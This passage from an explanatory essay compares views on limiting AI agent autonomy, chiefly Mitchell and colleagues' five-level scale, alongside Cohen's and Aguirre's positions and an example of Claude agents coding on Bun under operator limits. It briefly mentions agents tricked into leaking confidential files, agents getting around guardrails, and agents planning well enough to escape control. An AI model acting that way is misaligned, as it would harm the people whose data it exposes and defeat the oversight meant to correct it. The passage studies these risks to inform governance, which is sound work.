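Margaret Mitchell, who wants developers to name a system's uses and choose its data, has also argued for limiting autonomy directly. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, divide AI systems into five levels:

| Level | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only its output | The whole course of the program |
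| Router | When the program follows each prepared path | How each path works |
| Tool call | How prepared functions run | What functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which prepared functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it has the request |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" draws on research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports to consider how more autonomy would affect 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy, since an agent that needs less guidance can be more helpful. But the paper finds no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. It doesn't measure how often systems at each level of autonomy hurt people, so its conclusion that risk rises with autonomy is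 inferred from known weaknesses, though the argument is well supported.

Many of those weaknesses are ordinary. Language models make mistakes, and in a long series of actions one mistake leads to others. An outsider can trick an agent into sending confidential files. An agent with access to a bank account can empty it. Actions that seem safe separately can do harm together, which is also a problem with chains of services. People also tend to trust a system that is usually right, even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues describe a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

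Some of Mitchell and colleagues' reasons overlap with those of safety writers. They worry that an agent might get around its guardrails, and they mention the thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips at any cost. But many of the harms that concern them come from unreliable agents, whereas Cohen and colleagues fear agents that plan well enough to escape control. Greater accuracy would therefore reduce several of the risks that ethics writers describe but increase the one that Cohen and colleagues fear.

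The two sets of reasons also lead to different rules. Consider a clumsy agent that can write and run any code it likes. Aguirre's rules might treat it fairly leniently because it is weak in capability, but Mitchell and colleagues would oppose it. Now consider a brilliant long-term planner that can use only functions its developers have written. It would count as a multi-step agent, below the level that Mitchell and colleagues want to rule out, but Cohen and colleagues would ban it if it was capable enough. (All four judgments are inferences from the authors' criteria.)

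Mitchell and colleagues hold that if anyone builds AGI, people should always keep some control over it. They do not argue for narrow systems, and a general chatbot with no power to act could meet their requirement.

Full autonomy is harder to identify than the paper's table suggests, because the paper defines it in two ways. The table puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top level, which would cover Claude's work on Bun and probably most coding agents. Elsewhere, the paper defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". By that definition, Claude stayed below the top level as long as Sumner's limits held. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, still describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation, so that survey must be using the stricter definition.

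The stricter meaning is more useful, because a rule against running new code would ban an assistant that writes a short program and tests it in a sealed folder. But under the stricter meaning, safety depends on whether the constraints work. Mitchell and colleagues call for ways to verify that agents can't override the limits people set, much as Aguirre calls for guarantees. An instruction is a weak limit because it works only if the model follows it. Sumner used instructions to stop the copies of Claude from discarding each other's changes. When Bun's tests threatened to use up the machine's resources, he decided he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system restrict their memory and processing time, though the machine still crashed several times.
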